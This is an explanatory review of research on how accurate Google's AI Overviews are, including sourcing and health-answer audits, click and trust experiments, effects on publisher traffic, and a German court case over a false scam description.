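Each SimpleQA question must have one short answer, so the test leaves out "how" and "why" questions that ask for an explanation. Oumi's accuracy rate therefore does not cover these questions, which are the most likely to produce an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues included them but tested only whether the sources supported the explanations. Neither test would detect some errors, such as a necessary step missing from a "how" answer.

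### Are the cited sites better or worse than ordinary results?

A source can fully support a claim and still be wrong. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, demonstrated this with a blog post claiming he had beaten other journalists at a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that did not exist. A day later, Google ranked him first among tech journalists who were good at eating hot dogs, citing the championship. Google's spokesperson said most such examples involve searches people would not actually make.

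Researchers have tried to measure source quality on a larger scale by rating each website's credibility, and have reached opposite conclusions. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the links on the first page of ordinary results.

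In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found that AI Overviews cited fewer highly credible sites and more low-credibility sites than appeared in ordinary results. They ran 11,372 queries in seven countries in autumn 2024, then repeated them a year later and added 236 countries. The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources.

Xu and colleagues suggested that the broad categories in those ratings might explain the disagreement, because a careful newspaper and a partisan one can fall into the same category. This is probably not the main reason, since AI Overviews still scored higher when they repeated their analysis with factuality ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. A separate measure, based on how news sites link to each other, showed no significant difference.

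What each team counted as an ordinary result probably matters more. Xu and colleagues collected about 32 links from each results page, and half of them led to social media, video sites and forums. Grossman and colleagues, who also studied Google's first page, counted fewer than nine sources on average. A larger pool full of Facebook and YouTube links will have a low average, even if few readers get that far down. The comparison changes when it includes only the links near the top:

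| First-page links included | Average for AI Overview sources | Average for first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The figures for AI Overviews vary slightly because some queries had no rated link near the top. On average, the sources AI Overviews cited were slightly less credible than the first three search results. They were more credible only when compared with the first ten results or with all of them.

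The samples differ as well. Aral and colleagues took most of their queries from older research collections, and about two-thirds were questions. Xu and colleagues used current trends, half of them about sport, and collected their answers after the switch to Gemini 3. Aral and colleagues could rate only about a fifth of the links, and they combined the medium and low ratings into one "low credibility" group, so an increase in that group could come mostly from sites of medium credibility.

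Grossman and colleagues found roughly the same for a narrower set of queries about American politicians, using the same ratings. Sites of medium or low credibility made up 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews and 10.6% in ordinary results. Only 0.5% and 0.2%, respectively, were in the lowest category. For these queries, AI Overviews also cited government websites less often and well-known news organisations more often.

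On balance, AI Overviews seem to draw on sites of about the same quality as the top few ordinary results. Using better sites would not remove the unsupported claims, since Xu and colleagues found almost no connection between the credibility of an answer's sources and how faithfully the answer reflected them. One bad source can outweigh several good ones. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues captured an AI Overview that declared Paul the winner. It cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that result.

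### Pages that another model wrote

A newer concern is that a language model may have written the cited page. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment.

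Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that AI-written text is not necessarily poor, and people also write false pages, so this is not an error rate. Detectors of AI text also make mistakes, and the study covered chatbots rather than AI Overviews. The finding still exposes a weakness in tests of whether sources support an answer. If a claim invented by a model ends up on a website, a search engine can later retrieve the page and cite it. A checker would then mark the claim as supported, although no person had verified it.

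### Early tests with news articles

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University produced some of the most widely quoted figures. In 2024 it gave ChatGPT's search feature 200 quotations from known publications and asked where they came from. Aral and colleagues report that the answers were "confidently wrong" in 146 cases, or 73%.

*AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) covers the center's March 2025 test of eight AI search tools. The tools identified news articles incorrectly in more than 60% of cases, and Grok, the worst, did so in 94%.

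These rates are far higher than Oumi's because the task was different. The tools had to find the exact article a passage came from, and naming a site that had copied the article counted as a failure. Few people use search engines this way. The results matter to publishers, who want credit for their work, and they showed that the tools seldom reported when they could not find something. But they cover chatbots from early 2025 on a narrow task, so they are weak evidence of how often an AI Overview gives a wrong answer in 2026.

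### The missing comparison

Ordinary search results also mislead people, and none of these studies measured how often. The Decoder raised this objection to Oumi's test, arguing that the real question is whether people end up with more correct information than they would have had without AI Overviews. The harm that AI Overviews add depends on a difference between two error rates:

additional errors = searches with an AI Overview × (error rate with it − error rate with links alone)

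Oumi's result is compatible with AI Overviews either increasing or reducing errors compared with links. Suppose 9% of people who read an AI Overview come away with a wrong answer. If 6% of readers would have got it wrong from the links, only a third of the errors are additional. If 12% would have, AI Overviews prevent more errors than they cause.

A list of links has no single answer to grade, so measuring the second rate requires testing people as well as checking web pages. Researchers would have to give similar groups the same questions, with and without AI Overviews, and record what each group believed afterwards. Aral and colleagues cite two experiments of roughly this kind that used a search tool based on a language model. When the model was right, people using it were about as accurate as those using traditional search, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

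Outsiders cannot check Google's 2024 comparison with featured snippets because the company did not publish the data. SimpleQA gives indirect evidence of how well people could do with search links. Its answers came from browsing the web, so a patient searcher could in principle get nearly all of them right. Most people are less patient and may stop at the first plausible page.

Some wrong answers are easier than others to catch by checking a source. The Wikipedia page on the Bob Marley Museum gave both 1986 and 1987, so someone who checked it could easily have chosen the wrong year. In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He read in the AI Overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. Directly beneath it was a link to a newspaper article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

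## How reliable are the answers to health questions?

A wrong answer about a drug or a symptom can injure someone. The right answer may also depend on details that the query leaves out, such as the patient's age, other illnesses or stage of pregnancy. Many people act on what they read. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 85% of pregnant women had searched Google for information about pregnancy. More than 80% said that what they found online had at least a medium influence on their decisions, but only 42% had checked it with their doctors.

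Google has long held health pages to stricter standards than most others. It groups them with financial pages under the label "Your Money or Your Life", and its ordinary ranking favours academic and government sites over commercial ones, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). AI Overviews draw on that ranking, but this does not guarantee a good answer.

Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. The available evidence is about the answers, not the harm they cause. Some comes from journalists who collected bad examples, and some from researchers who graded large samples.

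### The Guardian's investigation

In early January 2026 the Guardian reported that some AI Overviews contained misleading medical advice. One advised people with pancreatic cancer against eating fatty food. According to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), specialists said that doctors normally recommend the reverse, and that patients who followed the answer could be more likely to die. Another listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without the caveat that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity, Android Authority reported. Someone with an abnormal result could have concluded that they were healthy. Digital Watch's *Concerns raised over Google AI Overviews and health advice* reported experts' warnings that such errors could delay diagnosis and treatment.

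Google disputed much of this. Its spokesperson said an internal team of clinicians had reviewed the queries and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites, according to ARY News' *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data*.

Both sides could be right about the liver tests. An AI Overview may accurately copy a range from a hospital's website that is correct for most adults. The claim is then supported by its source, but it can still mislead a patient whose normal range is different. The pancreatic cancer advice is harder to defend this way, because the specialists considered it wrong for the patients it addressed.

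Soon after the first report, Google stopped showing AI Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that both were gone. The Guardian found that searching for "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced an AI Overview. Storyboard18 reported that some hours later that search no longer showed one either, though Google still offered to answer the question in AI Mode. Google said that it did not comment on individual removals and that it focused on broad improvements.

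If Google did block these searches phrase by phrase, the fix was quick but narrow, because people can ask about a liver test in hundreds of ways and blocking one phrasing doesn't affect the others. The Guardian's examples also can't show how common such answers were, because its journalists were looking for bad ones.

### Pregnancy and baby care

Hu and colleagues, a team led from the University of Zurich, had already tried to measure this for one area of health. In April 2025 they sent Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care from a New York address. They took 1,037 from a public collection of real Bing searches. The other 471 were versions of 157 yes-or-no questions, worded either neutrally or to ask whether something was "safe" or "unsafe".

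AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions and featured snippets for 33%. Both appeared for 322 questions, and human coders judged the two answers inconsistent in 32.3% of these pairs. The figure rose to 40.7% when the coders compared only the text Google had highlighted, which may be all a hurried reader sees.

Direct contradictions were rare, making up 1.8% of the pairs, or about six. In one pair, feta could be unsafe during pregnancy according to the AI Overview, but the snippet listed it among the dairy foods that are safe to eat. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage, so the AI-generated answer was more cautious.

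Most of the other inconsistencies concerned numbers (18.7% of pairs) or differences in conditions, emphasis or severity (11.8%). Some were mild. For example, one AI Overview said that most babies can start eating cereal at around six months, while the snippet said that a child of seven or eight months can eat various foods, including infant cereals. Both statements can be true. The coders also did not determine which answer in each pair was right, so the 32.3% is not an error rate for AI Overviews. Google said in 2024 that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but the feta example makes that less reassuring because it shows that snippets can also be dangerously wrong.

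The coders also found medical safeguards, meaning advice to consult a health professional, in 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets. Google says that for many health queries AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, which is hard to reconcile with the 11% figure. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which questions need such advice. A parent asking how long baby acne lasts probably doesn't need it, but a pregnant woman asking about a medicine usually should get it.

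Two other results were more favourable to Google. The tone of the AI Overviews did not significantly follow the tone of the question, so asking whether a food was "unsafe" did not reliably produce a more negative answer. The researchers also found 157 AI Overviews in the code of results pages that Google had generated but not displayed. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of those displayed, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google's display rule was therefore filtering out some poor answers, at least on these subjects.

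### Grading answers against doctors' criteria

Agnoli and colleagues tested a much newer version of AI Overviews on 16–18 September 2026, with a wider range of questions. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing chatbots, and kept the 3,611 that were in English and that a medical professional could feasibly answer. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of them, so it was clearly not avoiding medical questions. Xu and colleagues had received one for only 26.6% of trending health queries, which are usually much shorter.

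Each HealthBench question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for judging the answer. Good content earns up to 10 points per criterion, and bad content loses up to 10. The score is a share of the points available:

score = (points earned − points deducted) ÷ maximum points available

Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for telling a patient to call the doctor, 7 for listing warning signs and 5 for explaining how a drug works, and deducts 8 for recommending a double dose after a missed one. An answer that lists the warning signs and explains the drug but also recommends the double dose earns 12 points and loses 8, for a score of 4 out of 20, or 20%.

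GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the AI Overviews against 41,180 criteria in all.

| Measure | AI Overviews assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points, all criteria | 3,474 | 38.2% |
| Share of points, accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Share of points, completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
| Made a specific claim that the rubric warned against | 2,065 | 22.2% |
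| Referred the user to care with appropriate urgency | 413 | 94.9% |

Answers lost accuracy points for false or misleading statements and for leaving out correct statements that the physicians wanted. Omissions accounted for 89% of the points lost and false or misleading statements for the other 11%, so an accuracy score of 54.2% does not mean that nearly half of the answers were false. Most of the weak answers, like the one on liver test ranges, were incomplete.

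The 22.2% figure is more worrying. It covers only questions where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. About 460 AI Overviews made at least one such claim. The general check often missed these claims, and 28% of the AI Overviews that passed it still included one. Some of these claims were inaccurate but not dangerous.

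The rate ranged from 13.0% for emergencies to 35.4% for questions where an oversimplified answer could leave out something the user needs for a decision. AI Overviews also did well at recognising emergencies, but 5.1%, or about 21, failed to refer people with appropriate urgency, and someone in those cases might have waited too long.

### Which sources the answers used

Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages that each AI Overview cited with the first five ordinary results for the same question. Only 44.4% of those results were also cited, even though AI Overviews with links cited 8.5 pages on average. The Cleveland Clinic, an American academic hospital, supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results and 4.7% of the citations. WebMD, a commercial health publisher, supplied 1.4% of the results and 2.0% of the citations. Sites of the U.S. National Institutes of Health supplied roughly 12% of each.

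The cited pages scored slightly lower than the ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility. The largest gap was in authorship, with 59% of the cited pages coming from a credentialed author or a recognised institution, compared with 64% of the ordinary results. These measures check for signs such as named authors, dates and funding disclosures, and a page can have all of them and still give bad advice. The gap may also be partly due to the longer list of sources, because a search engine that lists eight pages instead of five has to go further down its ranking. Hu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the whole first page and found the opposite. Among the most frequently linked sites, social media and shopping made up 17% of AI Overview sources but 35% of ordinary links.

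### How far to trust the scores

Few people search the way the HealthBench users wrote. The median question had 31 words and the longest had 899. About two-fifths were conversations with several messages, and the researchers sent each conversation to Google as a single query. Google has encouraged longer questions since it introduced AI Mode, so such queries are less strange than they were, but they are still unusual.

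To see whether this mattered, Agnoli and colleagues repeated their main analyses on the 1,714 single-message questions with no more than 44 words. The combined score for accuracy and completeness barely changed, from 39.3% to 39.6%, so length alone can't explain the low scores. But their published comparison does not include the 22.2% figure, so it is unclear how often short questions led to a claim that the physicians had warned against.

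The rubrics are a greater problem, because physicians wrote them for chatbots, which can give longer answers that meet more criteria. Some HealthBench questions are deliberately incomplete and reward a chatbot for asking for details, whereas an AI Overview normally has to answer at once. Others require advice suited to a particular country's guidelines, but the researchers set Google's location to the United States for every search. AI Overviews earned only 19.5% of the accuracy and completeness points on these global questions, their lowest score for any question type. The completeness score of 21.6% therefore probably makes AI Overviews look worse than they would to someone who wanted a short summary.

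No physician read the AI Overviews, but Agnoli and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's grading on 3,000 chatbot answers that physicians had already graded. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.71, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.68. This is only partly reassuring, because the check used 34 general criteria that apply to many questions, while the 22.2% figure depends on criteria written for individual questions.

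Small grading mistakes can also add up. If a rubric listed three claims to avoid and the grader wrongly detected each one 3% of the time, it would flag about 9% of answers that contained none of them. GPT-4.1 could equally have missed some bad claims. The researchers advise against treating the scores as absolute measures of quality.

Like the earlier accuracy studies, this one did not grade the ordinary search results for comparison. A small test of a different product suggests that whether AI answers or links work better depends on the task. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Australian researchers gave people eight tasks about finding their way around the health system, such as naming the service that assesses people for aged care. Those using Microsoft Copilot did better than those using Google on two tasks, with no clear difference on the other six.

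### Answers with no sources

In September 2026, 9.4% of the AI Overviews cited nothing. The share was 6.4% for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classified as low-risk and 17.6% for those they classified as high-risk. Most of this gap disappeared among the shorter questions, where the shares were 4.3% and 7.5%. Long queries seem to be the main reason that AI Overviews cited nothing, and many of the high-risk questions were long.

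AI Overviews without links scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% for those with links. Among those with links, an answer's score had almost no relation to the share of its statements that the cited pages supported. This may be because the model relied mainly on what it had learned in training, or because Google's software found some of the links after the model had begun to write, as the company's 2025 guidance suggests. Errors by the two grading models could also have hidden a real relation.

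### Why the support rates differ so much

Agnoli and colleagues checked citations with the public version of HallOumi, Oumi's checking model. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that it could check. Human coders then judged 100 statements and found HallOumi too strict. It had recognised 76.1% of the statements that the coders considered supported, and 90.9% of those that they considered unsupported. A standard formula corrects for both kinds of mistake:

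corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

This gives an estimate of 56.7%, with a wide margin of error, from 45% to 69%, because the coders judged so few statements. One unsupported statement was an instruction to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the linked pages contained.

Even the upper end of that range is far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found for trending queries. Oumi's own test of short factual questions produced a figure between the two.

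| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Short factual questions | Mostly long health questions |
| Checking model | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ | HallOumi, public version |
| Text checked | All readable pages cited anywhere in the answer | Passages that the links pointed to | Only pages linked beside the statement |
| Unit | Single claim | Single claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
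| Supported | 89% | 67% | 47%, or 57% corrected |

Health had the best support rate among the trending searches, so the subject itself does not explain the gap, although that category had only 74 AI Overviews. Difficulty probably explains part of it, because trending searches tend to be about recent events that many pages describe in similar words, while a patient's question may combine several symptoms and drugs. But difficulty made only a modest difference within the HealthBench questions. Before correction, HallOumi found support for 52.2% of statements in answers to the simplest questions and 46.3% in answers to the most complex.

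The checking models also erred in opposite directions. In the human checks, Grok's few mistakes were too generous, while HallOumi's were mostly too strict. HallOumi judged each section of a long page separately, so it could reject a sentence that combined facts from different pages. Checking single claims, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

The choice of which pages to check probably matters a great deal too. Suppose an AI Overview gives a safe dose of a painkiller and links to a page that describes only side effects, while a page linked two paragraphs later gives the dose. Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, and Agnoli and colleagues would not. Nobody has run both methods on the same answers, so nobody can calculate how much each difference contributes.

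The 56.7% also leaves out factual statements with no link beside them, which made up 20.8% of all the text that Agnoli and colleagues examined. If these count as unsupported, only about 40% of factual statements had a supporting link beside them. This lower figure is more relevant to a reader who wants to check a dose by clicking the nearest link.

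## What did users gain, and do they catch the mistakes?

A generative answer can save someone from opening several pages and piecing the information together. In March 2025 the typical AI Overview was 67 words long, which takes about 20 seconds to read. People can also ask directly for what they want to know. For example, a car buyer can ask a language model which of two cars has more cargo space for its length. With a traditional search engine, the buyer might search separately for each car's cargo space and length, then do the division.

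In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft asked 90 people to make five choices, each between two sport utility vehicles. They randomly gave each person either a list of links from Bing or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool finished faster, typed fewer but more complex queries, and were more satisfied. When the tool's information was reliable, they also chose about as accurately as people with links.

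### Google's evidence

Google presented its own evidence of these benefits at the 2025 hearing on antitrust remedies. Reid agreed that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results. She also testified that queries in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews launched. Pichai said users were asking longer and more complex questions.

The court's findings include the 1.5% to 2% rise in queries but not the comparison behind it. Google can measure the effect of AI Overviews on searching better than anyone else, because it can show them to one random group of users and withhold them from another. If the figure came from such a test, it would be good evidence that the answers led people to search more. If Google only compared queries before and after the launch, the rise could have had many other causes.

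The claim about people who use AI Overviews is harder to interpret. Someone who has just bought a puppy will ask Google a lot of "how" questions, which are the most likely to produce an AI Overview. Getting the puppy causes that person both to search more and to see more AI Overviews.

If people really are searching more, they may be asking questions they would not have bothered with before, or searching again because the first answer was incomplete. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy, because people can be happy with a wrong answer.

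### Hiding the answers

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of AI Overviews by removing them. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks.

The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. A control group of 396 people used Google as usual. For 374 others, the extension deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

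The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of them triggered an AI Overview. The first three rows below cover only the searches that triggered one, and the last row covers all searches by people who stayed for the full two weeks.

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on adverts, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
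| Searches per person | 98 | 93 |

AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% and increased zero-click searches by 33%. On searches that did not trigger an AI Overview, the groups with and without the feature behaved alike, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. According to PPC Land, a June 2026 revision changed the figures to 39.8% and 34.5%. Clicks on adverts did not change measurably, but they were so rare that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

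At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Both groups averaged between 4.0 and 4.1 on scales from 1 to 5, with no meaningful difference between them. More than 95% of each group had noticed no change to Google or were unsure, even though one group's AI Overviews had disappeared.

The AI Mode group gave much lower ratings, between 2.9 and 3.2. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get the ordinary results page back. But they had to use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a particular website, so their ratings are weak evidence about people who choose it.

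### How both findings could hold

Google reported that users searched more and were more satisfied, and the experiment found neither effect. The two results on searching don't conflict, because an experiment of this size could not have detected an increase of 2%. People who saw AI Overviews made about five more searches than people who did not, but individuals varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 fewer to 22 more. Agarwal and Sen's registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), had called for about 1,500 participants, which would have narrowed that range only a little.

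The findings on satisfaction are harder to reconcile. Google may have asked people about particular searches, while Agarwal and Sen asked about Google in general, and fewer than half of their participants' searches triggered an AI Overview. Someone who saved ten seconds on a few searches might still give Google a 4. The benefit could also be greater on phones, where opening and comparing pages is more awkward. The experiment makes a large gain for desktop users unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the small one that Google described.

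### Few readers open the sources

The fall in clicks reduces traffic to websites and also makes readers less likely to catch mistakes. Readers who open no other pages will usually notice a mistake in an AI Overview only if they already know the subject.

Few people check the answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing in March 2025.

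| Next action | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, people searched Google again or went to a site that was not in the results. The type of query could explain some of the gap, because a short factual question may need no click however Google answers it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data, accounting for the length and form of each query and each person's habits, and the differences remained. The researchers cautioned that their data could not establish a cause, but the later experiment varied only the AI Overview and found a similar fall in clicks.

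The 1% figure is probably too low. Pew Research Center repeated the searches in April to see what the pages contained, and recorded at most three cited links per AI Overview. Some people must have seen and clicked other links. Agarwal and Sen reported in ProMarket that links inside AI Overviews brought in about 8% of all clicks. That is at least three clicks per 100 AI Overviews, which is still very few.

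If people treated 1,000 wrong AI Overviews the way Pew Research Center's participants treated AI Overviews in general, about 10 readers would open a cited source, 80 would open an ordinary result, and 910 would open neither, though some of those might search again. Even the 90 who opened a page might not be checking the answer, and the page could contain the same mistake. People may be more careful when an answer looks odd or the stakes are high, but the browsing data cannot show whether they are.

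Checking was already uncommon before AI Overviews. On results pages without an AI Overview, people clicked a result only 15% of the time, and many presumably relied on the short extracts under the links. AI Overviews reduced checking further, and in the experiment the reduction was greatest among people over 37 and those comfortable with AI tools.

### When the tool is wrong

The car-buying experiment shows that people can choose wrongly when they don't check an AI tool's answers. For the last of five choices, Spatharioti and colleagues gave everyone a pair of cars that included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task called for cargo space with the back seats down, but the AI tool tended to report the 4Runner's space with the seats up, which made it look smaller than the other car when it was actually larger. Only 47% of people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those given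 links.

This is a rare direct comparison of how often people end up wrong with an AI answer and with links. The share of people who chose wrongly was 46 percentage points higher with the AI tool than with links when the tool erred, and about the same when it did not. Oumi found that AI Overviews were wrong on 9% of questions in a difficult test. At that error rate, if people relied on the tool to the same extent, about four more people in every 100 would choose wrongly than with links. This estimate is rough because it relies on one question, 90 people and a model from 2023.

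In a second experiment, the researchers coloured the parts of the AI tool's answers that were more likely to be wrong. People then spotted the errors much more often and made better decisions, with little change in speed or most other measures. A warning can therefore work if it marks the doubtful figure.

Children may be less able than adults to spot a bad answer. *Google Search*, a safety review by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, gave AI Overviews and AI Mode its lowest rating. It reported that both missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts in tests, and that their answers often failed in ways young users might not detect.

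### Why people trust the answers

People trusted search information less, on average, when they believed it came from AI, according to *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025). The 4,927 American adults in the study saw answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Everyone saw the same information, but some were told that AI had generated it and others that it came from traditional search.

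Adding links raised users' trust by as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were real. Few people open the sources, so a link can make an answer more convincing without making anyone more likely to find a mistake. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims in AI Overviews had no support in the cited pages, so the links sometimes lend credibility to claims they do not back up.

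Li and Aral also tested colours showing the model's confidence in each part of its answer. The colours made people less willing to trust or share the answer, even when they marked some parts as high-confidence. A search company trying to maximise trust would therefore keep the links and leave out the colours, even though the colours helped the car buyers.

Li and Aral told participants which answers came from AI. Readers of a real results page may not realise that an answer is AI-generated, so they may be less distrustful than the participants were.

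According to The Decoder, Google puts a warning on every AI-generated answer saying that it may include mistakes. Because the same warning appears on right and wrong answers, it doesn't help readers tell them apart. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on AI, financial and medical information, suggests that such warnings do little. Participants still considered AI content generally credible after being warned that it could be inaccurate or incomplete. Some took the warning as a sign of honesty, and one said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. The study also found signs that people used to AI products had stopped noticing the warnings.

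### Summaries can change opinions

People can also absorb a summary's point of view. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock results pages about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms.

People's attitudes moved towards whichever side the summary took, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). That effect is small for one person but could matter across an audience of billions. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing the summary at the top made the shift in attitudes somewhat larger.

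The experiment did not test false summaries or establish how long the effect lasts. A shift in attitude is also not a bad thing if the summary is fair. But summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue, and those people are also less likely to recognise a one-sided or mistaken answer.

### The effect on websites

Websites that depend on search lose readers when people stop clicking on results. Up to 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click to an outside website in the first four months of 2026, according to an analysis reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Vox Media began selling parts of its business that May, citing the "decimation of search traffic". Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews cannot account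 for all of the fall because they launched two years into that period.

A survey of large publishers, cited by Xu and colleagues, found a median drop of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The same researchers found adverts on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite, so a lost visit often means lost income. Google has argued that the clicks it still sends are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they opened or how quickly they left.

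According to an internal Google document shown in court, a page linked in an AI Overview gets more clicks than it would as an ordinary result. Both this and the overall loss in clicks could be true, because a few cited pages may gain clicks while the other results lose more.

Wikipedia's traffic figures are public, so researchers can estimate the effect of AI Overviews on that one site. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, whose readers were less exposed to AI Overviews. Suppose visits to an English article fall from 1,000 to 850, while visits to the German version fall 10%, from 200 to 180. Without AI Overviews, the English article might also have lost 10%, falling to 900. The method attributes the remaining drop from 900 to 850, about 5.6%, to AI Overviews.

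The paper's first draft, in February 2026, put the loss at about 15%, a figure other researchers have since repeated. It compared total views of English articles with views in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. A revised version counted only visits from search engines and used German and French for comparison. It found a loss of 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

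The result depends heavily on the comparison language. In the revised version, comparing with Japanese still gave a loss of 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan gave that result less weight because the Japanese edition's audience is less similar and the comparison covered a shorter period. About 5% is therefore the better estimate, though an imprecise one. It is much smaller than the 38% from the browser experiment partly because it covers English readers worldwide and includes searches that never produced an AI Overview.

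Lost visits could eventually make the answers less accurate. AI Overviews depend on pages that other people write and update. If fewer readers reach those pages, publishers earn less from maintaining them, and Wikipedia's volunteers have a smaller audience. Search engines would then have fewer good pages to retrieve, and more gaps like those that led to the advice about eating rocks. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe this feedback loop but did not measure it. Agarwal and Sen point out that publishers could cause similar damage by withholding their pages from AI systems to protect their traffic.

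## Who is held responsible when an answer is false?

Suppose a blogger falsely accuses a plumber of stealing from customers, and the post appears in Google's results. The plumber can sue the blogger but usually can't treat Google as the author, because Google only helped people find the post. But if the accusation is in text generated by Google's AI Overview, there may be no blogger to sue, and a court has to decide whether Google counts as the author.

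Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law distinguishes those who infringe someone's rights directly from those who only contribute indirectly. German courts have long treated search engines as indirect contributors. The operator becomes liable only if it leaves a clear violation in place after someone has reported it, a rule known as "notice and take-down".

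In 2018 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, reasoned that a search company normally has no contact with the people who write web pages, so it cannot investigate whether they are telling the truth. The court also said that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten the existence of search engines, without which people could not make sensible use of the internet. In 2013 the court had also limited Google's duties for autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a query, although it regarded the suggestions as Google's own.

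### Two publishers and a scam

In a judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court considered whether this protection covers AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a Munich publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

On 20 January 2026 someone searched for the shop's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps and demands for payment from customers who had already paid, and included advice on what to do. A second search six days later produced a similar answer.

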